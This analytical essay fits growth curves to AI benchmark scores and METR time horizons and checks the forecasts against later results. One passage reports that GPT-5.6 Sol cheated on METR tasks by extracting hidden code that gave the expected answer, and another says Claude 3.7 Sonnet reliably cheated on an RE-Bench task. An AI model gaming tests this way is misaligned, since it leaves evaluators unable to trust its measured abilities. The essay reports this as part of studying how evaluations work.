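| Suite | Frontier scores | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 |
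| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 |

Statisticians usually treat a gap of less than about two points as too small to favor one model over another. By that standard, the line is clearly the better model for MATH, and the S-curves are clearly better for GPQA Diamond.

Even the GPQA Diamond result is fragile. AIC penalizes extra parameters too lightly when there are few data points, and the standard correction is large here. With eight scores, it adds 30 points to each S-curve and 6 to the line, which turns the logistic's lead of 12.9 points into a deficit of about 11. If the published values are plain AIC, as Krakauer labels them, the straight line would rank first on all five suites after correction. Seven to ten scores are too few to justify a four-parameter curve, although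 a straight line can't hold forever either, since scores can't pass 100%.

With more scores, the rule could show which formula best summarizes the part of the curve already seen, but not why the curve has that shape. A straight line on MATH could mean either that ability rose steadily through tasks evenly spaced in difficulty or that it rose unevenly through tasks bunched together, because the score depends only on the combination of ability and task difficulty.

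## How have implied dates for cyber, biology and autonomy tests moved?

In early 2025, several forecasters published predictions with dates for Cybench, SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. Models have since passed 90% on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, at least in their developers' own runs, and have passed the human-expert level on RE-Bench. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), scores are still only about halfway up the scale, and the implied date for reaching 90% keeps moving later.

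### What forecasters expected in early 2025

Pimpale and colleagues made a low-elicitation forecast from 17 models they ran in one simple setup. Their high-elicitation forecast added the best results on public leaderboards. For RE-Bench, they had only METR's low-elicitation scores for eight models. The crossing dates below are for a score of 90% on the first two suites and 1 on RE-Bench.

| Suite | Elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Crossing date | 95% interval |
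|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | high | 87% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| SWE-bench Verified | low | 54% | January 2028 | – |
| Cybench | high | 66% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| Cybench | low | 55% | June 2027 | – |
| RE-Bench | low | 0.73 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

Elicitation alone moves the implied date for SWE-bench Verified by 22 months. It moves the Cybench date by only six months, probably because developers had put far less effort into getting good Cybench results.

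To get the intervals, Pimpale and colleagues resampled their data 10,000 times and recalculated the crossing date each time. All the distributions have a longer tail on the late side. One reason is that the wait equals the remaining distance in log-odds divided by the growth rate. If the distance is 2 and the rate is 1 per year, the wait is two years. A rate of 0.7 adds ten months, but a rate of 1.3 takes off less than six.

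The AI Digest, an online publication, asked 421 people to predict the best scores at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Suite | Score at the start | Median forecast | Actual | 80% ranges that contained the actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
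| RE-Bench | 0.60, or 0.61 after o3 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |

The survey's forecast for RE-Bench was much more accurate than Pimpale and colleagues' forecast. On the other two suites, the two sets of forecasts were close together and missed in the same direction. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because almost all their data came from models built before developers began training models to reason at length.

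Epoch AI read respondents' few dozen written explanations. On Cybench, many respondents cited the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending the existing trend. Many also expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would invite scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents reasoned from the S-curve itself. The best score was 72%, and they thought scores were on the steep part of the curve and would soon reach about 90%.

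### Two refits by hand

The survey medians are people's guesses, not fitted curves. But anyone who assumes a logistic with a ceiling of 100% can turn a starting score and a score one year later into a crossing date. Let a be the log-odds of the starting score and b the log-odds a year later. The growth rate is then b − a per year, and the log-odds of 90% are ln 9 = 2.20, so

years from the start to 90% = (2.20 − a) / (b − a)

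Cybench started 2025 at 35%, so a = ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.62.

- With the forecast of 62%, b is 0.49 and the growth rate is 1.11. The wait is 2.82/1.11 = 2.5 years, which gives July 2027.
- With the actual 82%, b is 1.52 and the growth rate is 2.14. The wait is 2.82/2.14 = 1.3 years, which gives April 2026.

SWE-bench Verified started at 71.7%, so a = ln(0.717/0.283) = 0.93.

- With the forecast of 88%, b is 1.99 and the growth rate is 1.06. The wait is 1.27/1.06 = 1.2 years, which gives March 2026.
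- With the actual 80.9%, b is 1.44 and the growth rate is 0.51. The wait is about 2.5 years, which gives June 2027.

One year of results moved the implied date for Cybench 15 months earlier and the one for SWE-bench Verified 15 months later. Both suites test skill with code, and many of the same models set records on both.

### On SWE-bench Verified, the refit made the forecast worse

Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified in April 2026, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' documents. That was 14 months before the refit's date but only about a month after the date that Pimpale and colleagues had given a year earlier, and the survey median had implied the same month. Keeping the earlier forecast would have been more accurate than refitting the curve with data from 2025.

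The log-odds of the best score rose by 0.51 per year during 2025 and by 4.9 per year over the next three months. A logistic curve with a ceiling fixed at 100% can't match both rates, because its log-odds grow at a constant rate.

The slow rate for 2025 depends partly on which score is used as the starting point. OpenAI announced o3's 71.7% in December 2024, so that jump falls just before the starting date. Starting from the earlier record of 55.0% and keeping the final score of 80.9% gives a growth rate of 1.24 and a crossing date of August 2026, ten months sooner. The data don't determine which starting score is right, and with only two points, the choice affects the estimate as much as the new result does.

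Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that the 2025 score wasn't closer to 90%. It suggested that models might still fail some problems or that chance might be responsible, and thought that forecasters shouldn't change their views much. That was good advice, but the later scores also need some caution. Claude Mythos 5 reached 95.5% in June 2026, slightly above the 90–95% ceiling implied by Epoch AI's estimate of faulty tasks, so some of the rise may come from models having seen the solutions in training. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* adds that Anthropic averaged this score over five trials at the model's maximum effort setting. A leaderboard entry from 2025 may not have been measured the same way.

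### On Cybench, the score arrived even sooner

The Cybench forecast improved after the refit but was still slightly late. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview compares four Anthropic models on Cybench. Because of infrastructure limits, Anthropic runs only 35 of the 40 tasks that Zhang and colleagues collected. It usually gives each model 30 trials per task.

| Model | Release | Average success on one attempt |
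|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 96% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% |

AI World describes the Opus 4.6 result as success within 30 attempts rather than on the first. Even if that is right, Sonnet 4.6 passed 90% in the same month, two months before both the refit's date and the start of Pimpale and colleagues' 95% interval, and ten months before their best guess.

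These scores don't quite prove that models reached 90% on the full suite, since a model that solved all 35 tasks and failed the five omitted ones would score 87.5%. The end-2025 score is also uncertain, because Opus 4.5's 89% on the subset could correspond to anything from 78% to 90% on all 40 tasks. Using 89% instead of the survey's 82% would move the implied crossing date from April 2026 to December 2025.

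Once a score reaches 100%, its log-odds are infinite, so nobody can refit the curve. AI World reports that Anthropic called Cybench "no longer useful for tracking capability progression" in its card for Opus 4.6. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had no section on Cybench or SWE-bench Verified. Harder tests had replaced both, so the two series effectively stop in mid-2026.

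### Later cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures cyber skill with a time horizon, as METR does for software. Its horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute put the doubling time at about eight months in November 2025 and had revised it to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

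Suppose the horizon is one hour and must double five times to reach 32 hours. That would take 40 months at the growth rate estimated in November and about 24 months at the rate estimated in February. An exponential has no ceiling or midpoint to estimate, so this shift comes entirely from the change in the estimated growth rate. The next estimate will be harder because the newest models can complete nearly all of the institute's tasks, and their horizons have very wide error ranges.

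Scores on the newer suites are back on the lower part of the curve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models released about two months apart, GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. In one of its suites, FrontierCyber, models attack real software and hardware with no planted flaws. The last column below uses the same log-odds method as before.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Further wait for 90% |
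|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 3 months |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 1 month |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 7 months |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 5 months |

These estimated waits are very unreliable because each is based on only two scores, and both scores are well below 50% on the medium and hard tasks. The estimates also put the hard tasks before the medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels don't match how difficult the tasks are for models. Neither model solved any task in the fourth group, elite, so log-odds can't be used to estimate a date for it.

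### RE-Bench and the AI 2027 forecast

The best-known forecast for RE-Bench comes from AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. In its *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI system would be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company faster and more cheaply than the company's best engineer. One of their two methods starts from the date when RE-Bench saturates, which they defined as reaching a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best human.

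They used five of the seven tasks, leaving out one that was too easy to pass by luck over repeated attempts and one on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. They fitted a logistic to the record scores over time, with a floor of 0. They drew the ceiling from a bell curve centered on 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25, rather than estimating it from the scores, which had reached only about 0.6. The fitted curve reached 1.5 sometime in 2026. Changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved that date by about half a year, which they considered a small effect.

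In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal objected to almost every step. When titotal fitted the same scores with a free ceiling, the curve implied that RE-Bench scores were already near their maximum. titotal didn't believe this result either, and used it to show that such early scores can't determine a ceiling. Lifland and Jurkovic had therefore guessed the ceiling, and had tested only values well above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the score would never reach saturation.

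titotal also found that the fit played no part in the final simulation. Each forecaster had entered a personal range for the saturation date, with 80% confidence. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The logistic had given a range from early 2026 to early 2027. Lifland told titotal that the fit had informed these ranges. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. They also qualified their remark about the ceiling, which now says that it makes little difference "within this range".

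The best RE-Bench score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, almost double the plateau of titotal's free fit. The table shows refits of the curve with different ceilings, each rising from 0.61 at the start of the year to 1.13 at the end.

| Assumed ceiling | Implied date for a score of 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | September 2026 |
| 2.0 | October 2026 |
| 1.75 | December 2026 |
| 1.67 | February 2027 |
| 1.6 | May 2027 |
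| 1.5 or lower | never |

Saturation dates differ by less than four months across the range of ceilings that Lifland and Jurkovic tested, so their claim holds within that range. titotal is also right, because a ceiling only slightly below the range would delay saturation into 2027 or rule it out. With Lifland and Jurkovic's preferred ceiling of 2.0, the scores through 2025 support their forecast of saturation in 2026.

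It is unclear whether any model has reached an average of 1.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97% on METR's pass-or-fail version, but even 100% there wouldn't show an average of 1.5. The series was also noisy, because a rise of 0.5 on one of five tasks raises the average by 0.1, which is more than three times the gap between the survey's forecast of 1.1 and the result.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also fitted an S-curve to RE-Bench, with 1.5 as the maximum score, and expected models to solve the suite in 2027. It argued that the choice of maximum has little effect on the extrapolation because the scores were still far below it. The choice does have little effect on how well the curve fits the scores, but it affects the date more. With k = 2 per year, going from 0.61 to 1.35 takes 15 months if the maximum is 1.5 and nine months if it is 2.0.

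### Biology

Epoch AI used the same method for biology. It kept only the scores of models that set a record when released, rescaled them so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, and fitted a logistic curve to the scores by date. It concluded that models were on course to solve tests with open-ended biology questions by 2030, though with large uncertainty. Its main example was ProtocolQA, which asks about laboratory procedures.

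ProtocolQA is hard to follow over time because it has two versions, the original multiple-choice test and a harder one without answer options, which Epoch AI used. Developers also don't always give enough detail for their results to be compared. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked model reports against a list of items that readers need to know about a test. OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met 11 of the 20 items that applied to its ProtocolQA result.

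The VCT has a longer public record. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8% on the test. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* tested 27 models and found that the top score on the text-only version more than quadrupled in about three years. The test was already central to *AI and Biological Risk*, which forecast biology thresholds when o3 held the record.

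No one seems to have published a refit of an S-curve to VCT scores, but the log-odds method works here too. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists scores by release date, and three of them set a record: OpenAI's o1 with 35% in December 2024, o3 with 44% in April 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 with 48% in November 2025. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that helped create the test, gives a score of about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Each line below runs from o1's score to the latest one, with a ceiling of 100%.

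| Latest model | Score | Growth rate per year | Further wait for 90% | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 44% | 1.05 | 2.3 years | August 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | 0.56 | 4.1 years | December 2029 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54% | 0.49 | 4.2 years | September 2030 |

In the 15 months between o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the implied date moved later by three years. Least-squares lines through all the points give similar dates for the last two rows (February 2030 and December 2030), so the shift doesn't depend on using only the first and last scores.

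The first date was the least reliable because it came from two scores only four months apart. If o3 had scored one point lower, the date would have been four months later. The later dates depend on which results belong in the series. LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test* lists 61% for Grok-4.1 Thinking, which xAI released in November 2025. Using this score instead of Opus 4.5's would have put the crossing in mid-2027, two and a half years sooner. But the page describes the test as a text test and lists no other model, so the score may come from the text-only questions and shouldn't be mixed with the rest.

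Refusals also distort biology test scores, because a developer that makes its model more cautious can lower the model's score without making it less capable. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its other biology tests, and corrected their scores for this. It also tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that had no safeguards and no trained tendency to refuse.

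### Which shifts are larger than sampling noise?

The table gives the implied 90% dates for the three suites scored as pass rates. The standard errors are rough. They come from the sampling errors in the first and last scores, assuming each suite's tasks are a random sample, so that the log-odds of a pass rate p on n tasks have a standard error of 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). They don't account for the effects of elicitation or for uncertainty about the ceiling or the shape of the curve.

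| Suite | Score added | Test conditions | Implied 90% date | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 62%, survey median | forecast for end-2025 | July 2027 | – |
| Cybench | 82%, record at end-2025 | no hints about subtasks | April 2026 | 3 months |
| Cybench | 89%, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 of 40 tasks | December 2025 | 2 months |
| Cybench | 100%, Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 of 40 tasks | passed by February 2026 | – |
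| SWE-bench Verified | 88%, survey median | forecast for end-2025 | March 2026 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9%, record at end-2025 | best reported result | June 2027 | 7 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9%, Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's own result | passed by April 2026 | – |
| VCT | 44%, o3 | TakeoverBench's list | August 2027 | 13 months |
| VCT | 48%, Claude Opus 4.5 | TakeoverBench's list | December 2029 | 16 months |
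| VCT | 54%, GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio, without OpenAI's Codex software | September 2030 | 12 months |

The first Cybench shift is larger than noise. If the true pass rate at the end of 2025 had been 62%, a score of 82% on 40 tasks would have been 2.6 standard errors above it. The further shift to December 2025 is small enough to be noise, and the set of tasks also changed.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so its scores are much more precise. The record of 80.9% was nearly five standard errors below the forecast of 88%, so forecasters clearly overestimated progress in 2025. The implied date is less certain. Its shift of 15 months is only about twice the standard error of seven months. The jump in early 2026 is far too big to be chance. At the 2025 rate, the score would have been about 83% in April, and Mythos Preview beat that by more than six standard errors.

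For the VCT, the 19-point rise from o1 to GPT-5.6 Sol is more than four standard errors on the original test's 322 questions, so virology scores did improve. But none of the shifts in the implied date clearly exceeds noise. The move from August 2027 to December 2029, which a forecaster could have reported in late 2025, is about 1.8 standard errors after allowing for the o1 score that both dates share. A few lucky or unlucky questions could have produced it. The move to September 2030 is well within the error.

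### Developers' own thresholds

Forecasters chose 90% as a convenient marker. Developers have made their decisions about dangerous capability at quite different scores.

The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025. The median respondent gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. Epoch AI thinks respondents mainly underestimated how much models could help people without expert training. On TakeoverBench's list, no model had yet reached 50% on the VCT. Someone watching for a VCT score of 90% would have expected it between 2027 and 2030, years after OpenAI decided it needed stronger safeguards.

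Cyber followed a similar pattern on the newer suites. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biology. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) called GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, which is above High. Astra solved 59% of CyScenarioBench and 39% of FrontierCyber's hard tasks.

On autonomy, the best RE-Bench score passed 1, the level of human experts, before the end of 2025. But in July 2026, OpenAI still judged that no GPT-5.6 model reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and in September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as well below its human researchers and engineers in capability. RE-Bench tasks are self-contained and give clear feedback, unlike most research, so an AI system can do very well on them long before it can replace a researcher.

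## Can an S-curve fit show that AI progress is already slowing?

In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons (the task lengths that models complete half the time). The fit put the midpoint at June 6, 2025. If that was right, AI progress had already been slowing for eight months. METR saw exponential growth in the same data. Results from newer models have since made it possible to check both readings.

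### The midpoint of June 6, 2025

In the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. A straight line fit the logarithms with an R² of 0.98. They also considered an S-curve, but its midpoint lay far in the future.

Ge and colleagues took METR's horizons for 15 models that led the field when they came out, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted

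h(d) = γ · σ(δ1·d + δ2)

where h is the horizon of a model released on date d. This is the usual logistic in other symbols. γ is the ceiling, δ1 is the growth rate, and the midpoint is the date at which δ1·d + δ2 equals zero. They chose the three parameters that minimized the average squared gap between the curve and the horizons.

They then compared this curve with METR's exponential and with three versions of a second model, which treats basic ability and reasoning separately.

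| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 511.80 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,874.67 |

These errors must be in squared minutes, because the longest horizon in the data was under three hours. Their square roots give a typical error of 5 minutes for the single S-curve and 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

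Ge and colleagues wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They tested each curve only on the data used to fit it, and they conceded that the comparison of errors is unfair because the fits minimized different quantities. The later version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in its abstract they keep the disclaimer about forecasting and ask for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

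### Why the two fits disagree

Ge and colleagues measured the single S-curve's errors in minutes, while METR measures errors in the logarithm of minutes. We can roughly reconstruct the S-curve to see how much this matters. METR estimated a horizon of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, from July. The curve must therefore have been at about 105 minutes at its midpoint, June 6. A logistic is at half its ceiling at the midpoint, so the ceiling was about 210 minutes, or three and a half hours. A growth rate of about 3 per year then fits the other horizons best.

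This curve gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of about 15 seconds, while METR measured 5.4 minutes. The curve is too low by a factor of 20, but the gap is only 5 minutes, so it adds no more to the total error than a 3% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes. For GPT-2, the curve gives less than a thousandth of a second, when the real figure is probably around one second, but this error adds almost nothing to the total. The fit therefore depends nearly entirely on the models of 2025.

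On a logarithmic scale, an error of a factor of two counts the same for every model. This also suits the data better, because METR's uncertainty in minutes grows with the horizon. Its 95% interval was 2.5 to 10 minutes for GPT-4 and 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Squared error in minutes therefore gives the most weight to the least certain measurements.

Recent models may still deserve more attention, because a long trend can hide a slowdown at its end. METR's figures hinted at one, though its size depends on which model ends the series. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, the horizon doubled about every 100 days. From o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it doubled about every 250 days. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR measured Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes. If the series ends with Opus 4.5 instead, the doubling time since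 o3 is about 140 days.

METR published that figure on December 19, 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. Adding it to the fit, with errors still measured in minutes, makes the midpoint almost arbitrary. In a rough refit, a ceiling of 10 hours, a ceiling of 33 hours and no ceiling give total squared errors within about 3% of one another. The 10-hour ceiling puts the midpoint in early 2026, the 33-hour ceiling puts it in December 2026, and the curve with no ceiling has no midpoint. Because a time horizon has no maximum, only the data limit the ceiling γ.

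METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes the same objection to logistic fits. It also says the logistic fits poorly, which is harder to defend. A logistic with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential, so the best logistic can't fit noticeably worse than the best exponential on the same measure of error.

### A second model, with reasoning

The second model in the paper rests on a more interesting idea. Ge and colleagues suggest that progress in basic language models was already levelling off when developers began training models to reason at length, and that this kept the overall trend going. For a reasoning model, the horizon is

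h(d) = γ1 · b(d) · (1 + γ2 · r(d))

where b is basic ability, r is the quality of reasoning, and both follow S-curves. For other models, the reasoning term is zero. The fit put the midpoint for basic ability at November 21, 2024, and the midpoint for reasoning at June 6, 2026, which was then still four months away. So the paper contains two quite different forecasts. In one, growth had been slowing since mid-2025. In the other, horizons would stay close to METR's exponential until July 2026.

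Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about products of S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints. Such a product keeps growing fast until the last midpoint and then levels off. In between, its percentage growth rate falls each time one of the components passes its midpoint. In METR's record, growth sped up instead, with a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 but 109 days from 2024 on. The full model can produce a speed-up because reasoning enters partway through. But it has no third component, so it must eventually level off. Ge and colleagues write that the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive, and that only domain knowledge can answer that.

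The error table can't show whether AI progress is slowing either. The version with two exponentials contains a plain exponential as a special case, because setting γ2 to zero leaves only b(d). If it were fitted and scored in the same way as METR's curve, it should fit at least as well. Its error is instead eight times as large, because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to passes and failures on individual tasks, then scored them on horizons in minutes. A low error in the table may therefore reflect the fitting method more than how AI is growing.

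### What the next models scored

The table compares METR's later measurements with the reconstructed S-curve. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In the last row, a work week is 40 hours.

| Model | Released | METR's horizon | 95% interval | S-curve | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (last in the fit) | November 2025 | 2.9 hours | 1.4 to 6.9 | 2.8 hours | 1.0 |
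| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20 | 2.8 hours | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 | 3.1 hours | 3.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | – | 3.4 hours | 12 |

The miss on Opus 4.5 is weak evidence by itself, since its interval includes the curve. But the interval for Opus 4.6 starts well above the curve's ceiling of 3.5 hours.

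METR changed its tasks between these measurements, so the comparison isn't quite fair. In early 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Raising the whole S-curve by the same 55% gives a ceiling of about 5.4 hours. The best estimate for Opus 4.6 is still more than twice that.

The enlarged suite soon ran short of hard tasks as well. It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the other lengths. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Small choices now had large effects on the results. For example, when METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7.

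GPT-5.6 Sol was harder still to measure. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested on its standard setup, such as extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists three possible horizons:

- about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure
- about 71 hours if the runs with cheating are left out
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

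METR considers none of these figures robust. A forecaster who plotted the first figure after Opus 4.6's 12 hours would have seen a plateau, while plotting the second would have shown growth speeding up.

METR replaced the suite in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from February, had described a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026 as one possible path, but there is no sign of that slowdown so far.

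The second model by Ge and colleagues appears to have failed too, though less badly. Extending METR's seven-month trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a time horizon of about 6 hours in early July 2026. In the model, reasoning would then be at its midpoint and basic ability close to its ceiling, so the horizon could only roughly double, to perhaps 13 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about three times that by September.

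METR's long-run exponential was also too low. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours on the enlarged suite, the best horizon would reach about 15 hours in September 2026 if it doubled every 196 days. An exponential forecast depends on where the fit starts. On the same suite, the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, which gives 26 hours, and the doubling time since 2024 is 89 days, which gives 56. Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40. By early March, Cotra already considered this much too conservative.

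All these horizons come from tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. For its November update, METR also tried tasks that require judgment. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to calculate that horizons extrapolated from METR's data, at 80% success, are 33 times OpenAI's own and 41 times Google's. These gaps don't show whether progress is slowing, since real work may be harder than test tasks. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. Four months is a short record, but progress could be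 slower on real work than on tests.

### Should a trend be expected to last as long again?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, ranked the Wharton paper first in a mock hall of fame for misidentified S-curves. He agrees that every exponential bends eventually, but he objects to assuming that it is bending at the moment of analysis, which is where early fits tend to put the midpoint anyway.

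Alexander prefers to forecast the bend by understanding what drives the trend, such as data center construction and the speed of algorithmic progress. For someone who doesn't understand the process, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend should be expected to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If AI's rapid improvement began in 2019, the rule implies about seven more years of it from 2026.

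The rule follows from one assumption, that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction f of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the trend has lasted T years, its total life is T/f, and

P(it lasts at least s more years) = P(T/f − T ≥ s) = P(f ≤ T/(T + s)) = T/(T + s)

For T = 7, the chance of at least seven more years is 7/14, or one half. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, which is Alexander's figure of 22%. The essay says that the wait is seven years "on average", but seven years is the median, and the average of this distribution is infinite.

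The rule is useful for answering someone who claims, without a model of the process, that the trend is ending now. But its forecast is extremely vague, with a 95% range for the trend's remaining life of about two months to 273 years.

The chance that the trend will end soon also depends on when it began. METR's time horizons have grown markedly faster since 2024. If we count that faster growth as the trend, it was about two years old in early 2026, and the chance that it would end within another two years was 50% rather than 22%. The data don't settle which start date is right.

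The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people write about AI progress when it is unusually fast or when they suspect that it is about to stall. Either could make the present an atypical moment.

Taken literally, the median forecast of seven more years of doubling every 3.6 months would also extend a time horizon of one work week to more than 200,000 years of human work. Writing for METR, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors warns that even horizons of months are poorly defined, because METR's tasks are self-contained and most months-long human projects require collaboration. The measure would probably stop making sense long before the seven years were up. Alexander also questions what the distribution behind the 22% would mean for AI.

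### Four shapes that fit equally well

Ge and colleagues fitted their growth curves in different ways, so they could not compare the curves fairly. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, solves this problem by fitting four curve shapes to the same task results with the same method.

As in the model by Ho and colleagues, success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty, but here each task has its own difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a person needs, plus a random amount because tasks of equal length are not equally hard. As a function of release date, ability can follow a straight line (exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic curve (faster than exponential growth), a power law (growth that can be faster or slower than exponential), or an S-curve with a ceiling.

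All four shapes fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about 6 points, and their predicted probabilities were almost equally well calibrated. But their forecasts were very different. The table shows when the horizon would reach one month and 125 years under each shape, with 95% intervals.

| Shape of ability over time | One month | 125 years |
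|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

Each interval is calculated as if its own curve shape were correct. The straight line's interval at 125 years is a little over two years wide, but switching to the quadratic moves the date two and a half years earlier, and the S-curve gives no date at all. A forecaster who reports one row with its interval therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty.

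The reanalysis also tried a curve in which ability becomes infinite on a particular date, but the data barely changed the estimate of that date from the prior. When the power law allowed growth to be either faster or slower than exponential, the data did not support slower growth. The scores available in early 2026 therefore showed no clear sign of a slowdown, but they couldn't rule out a ceiling.

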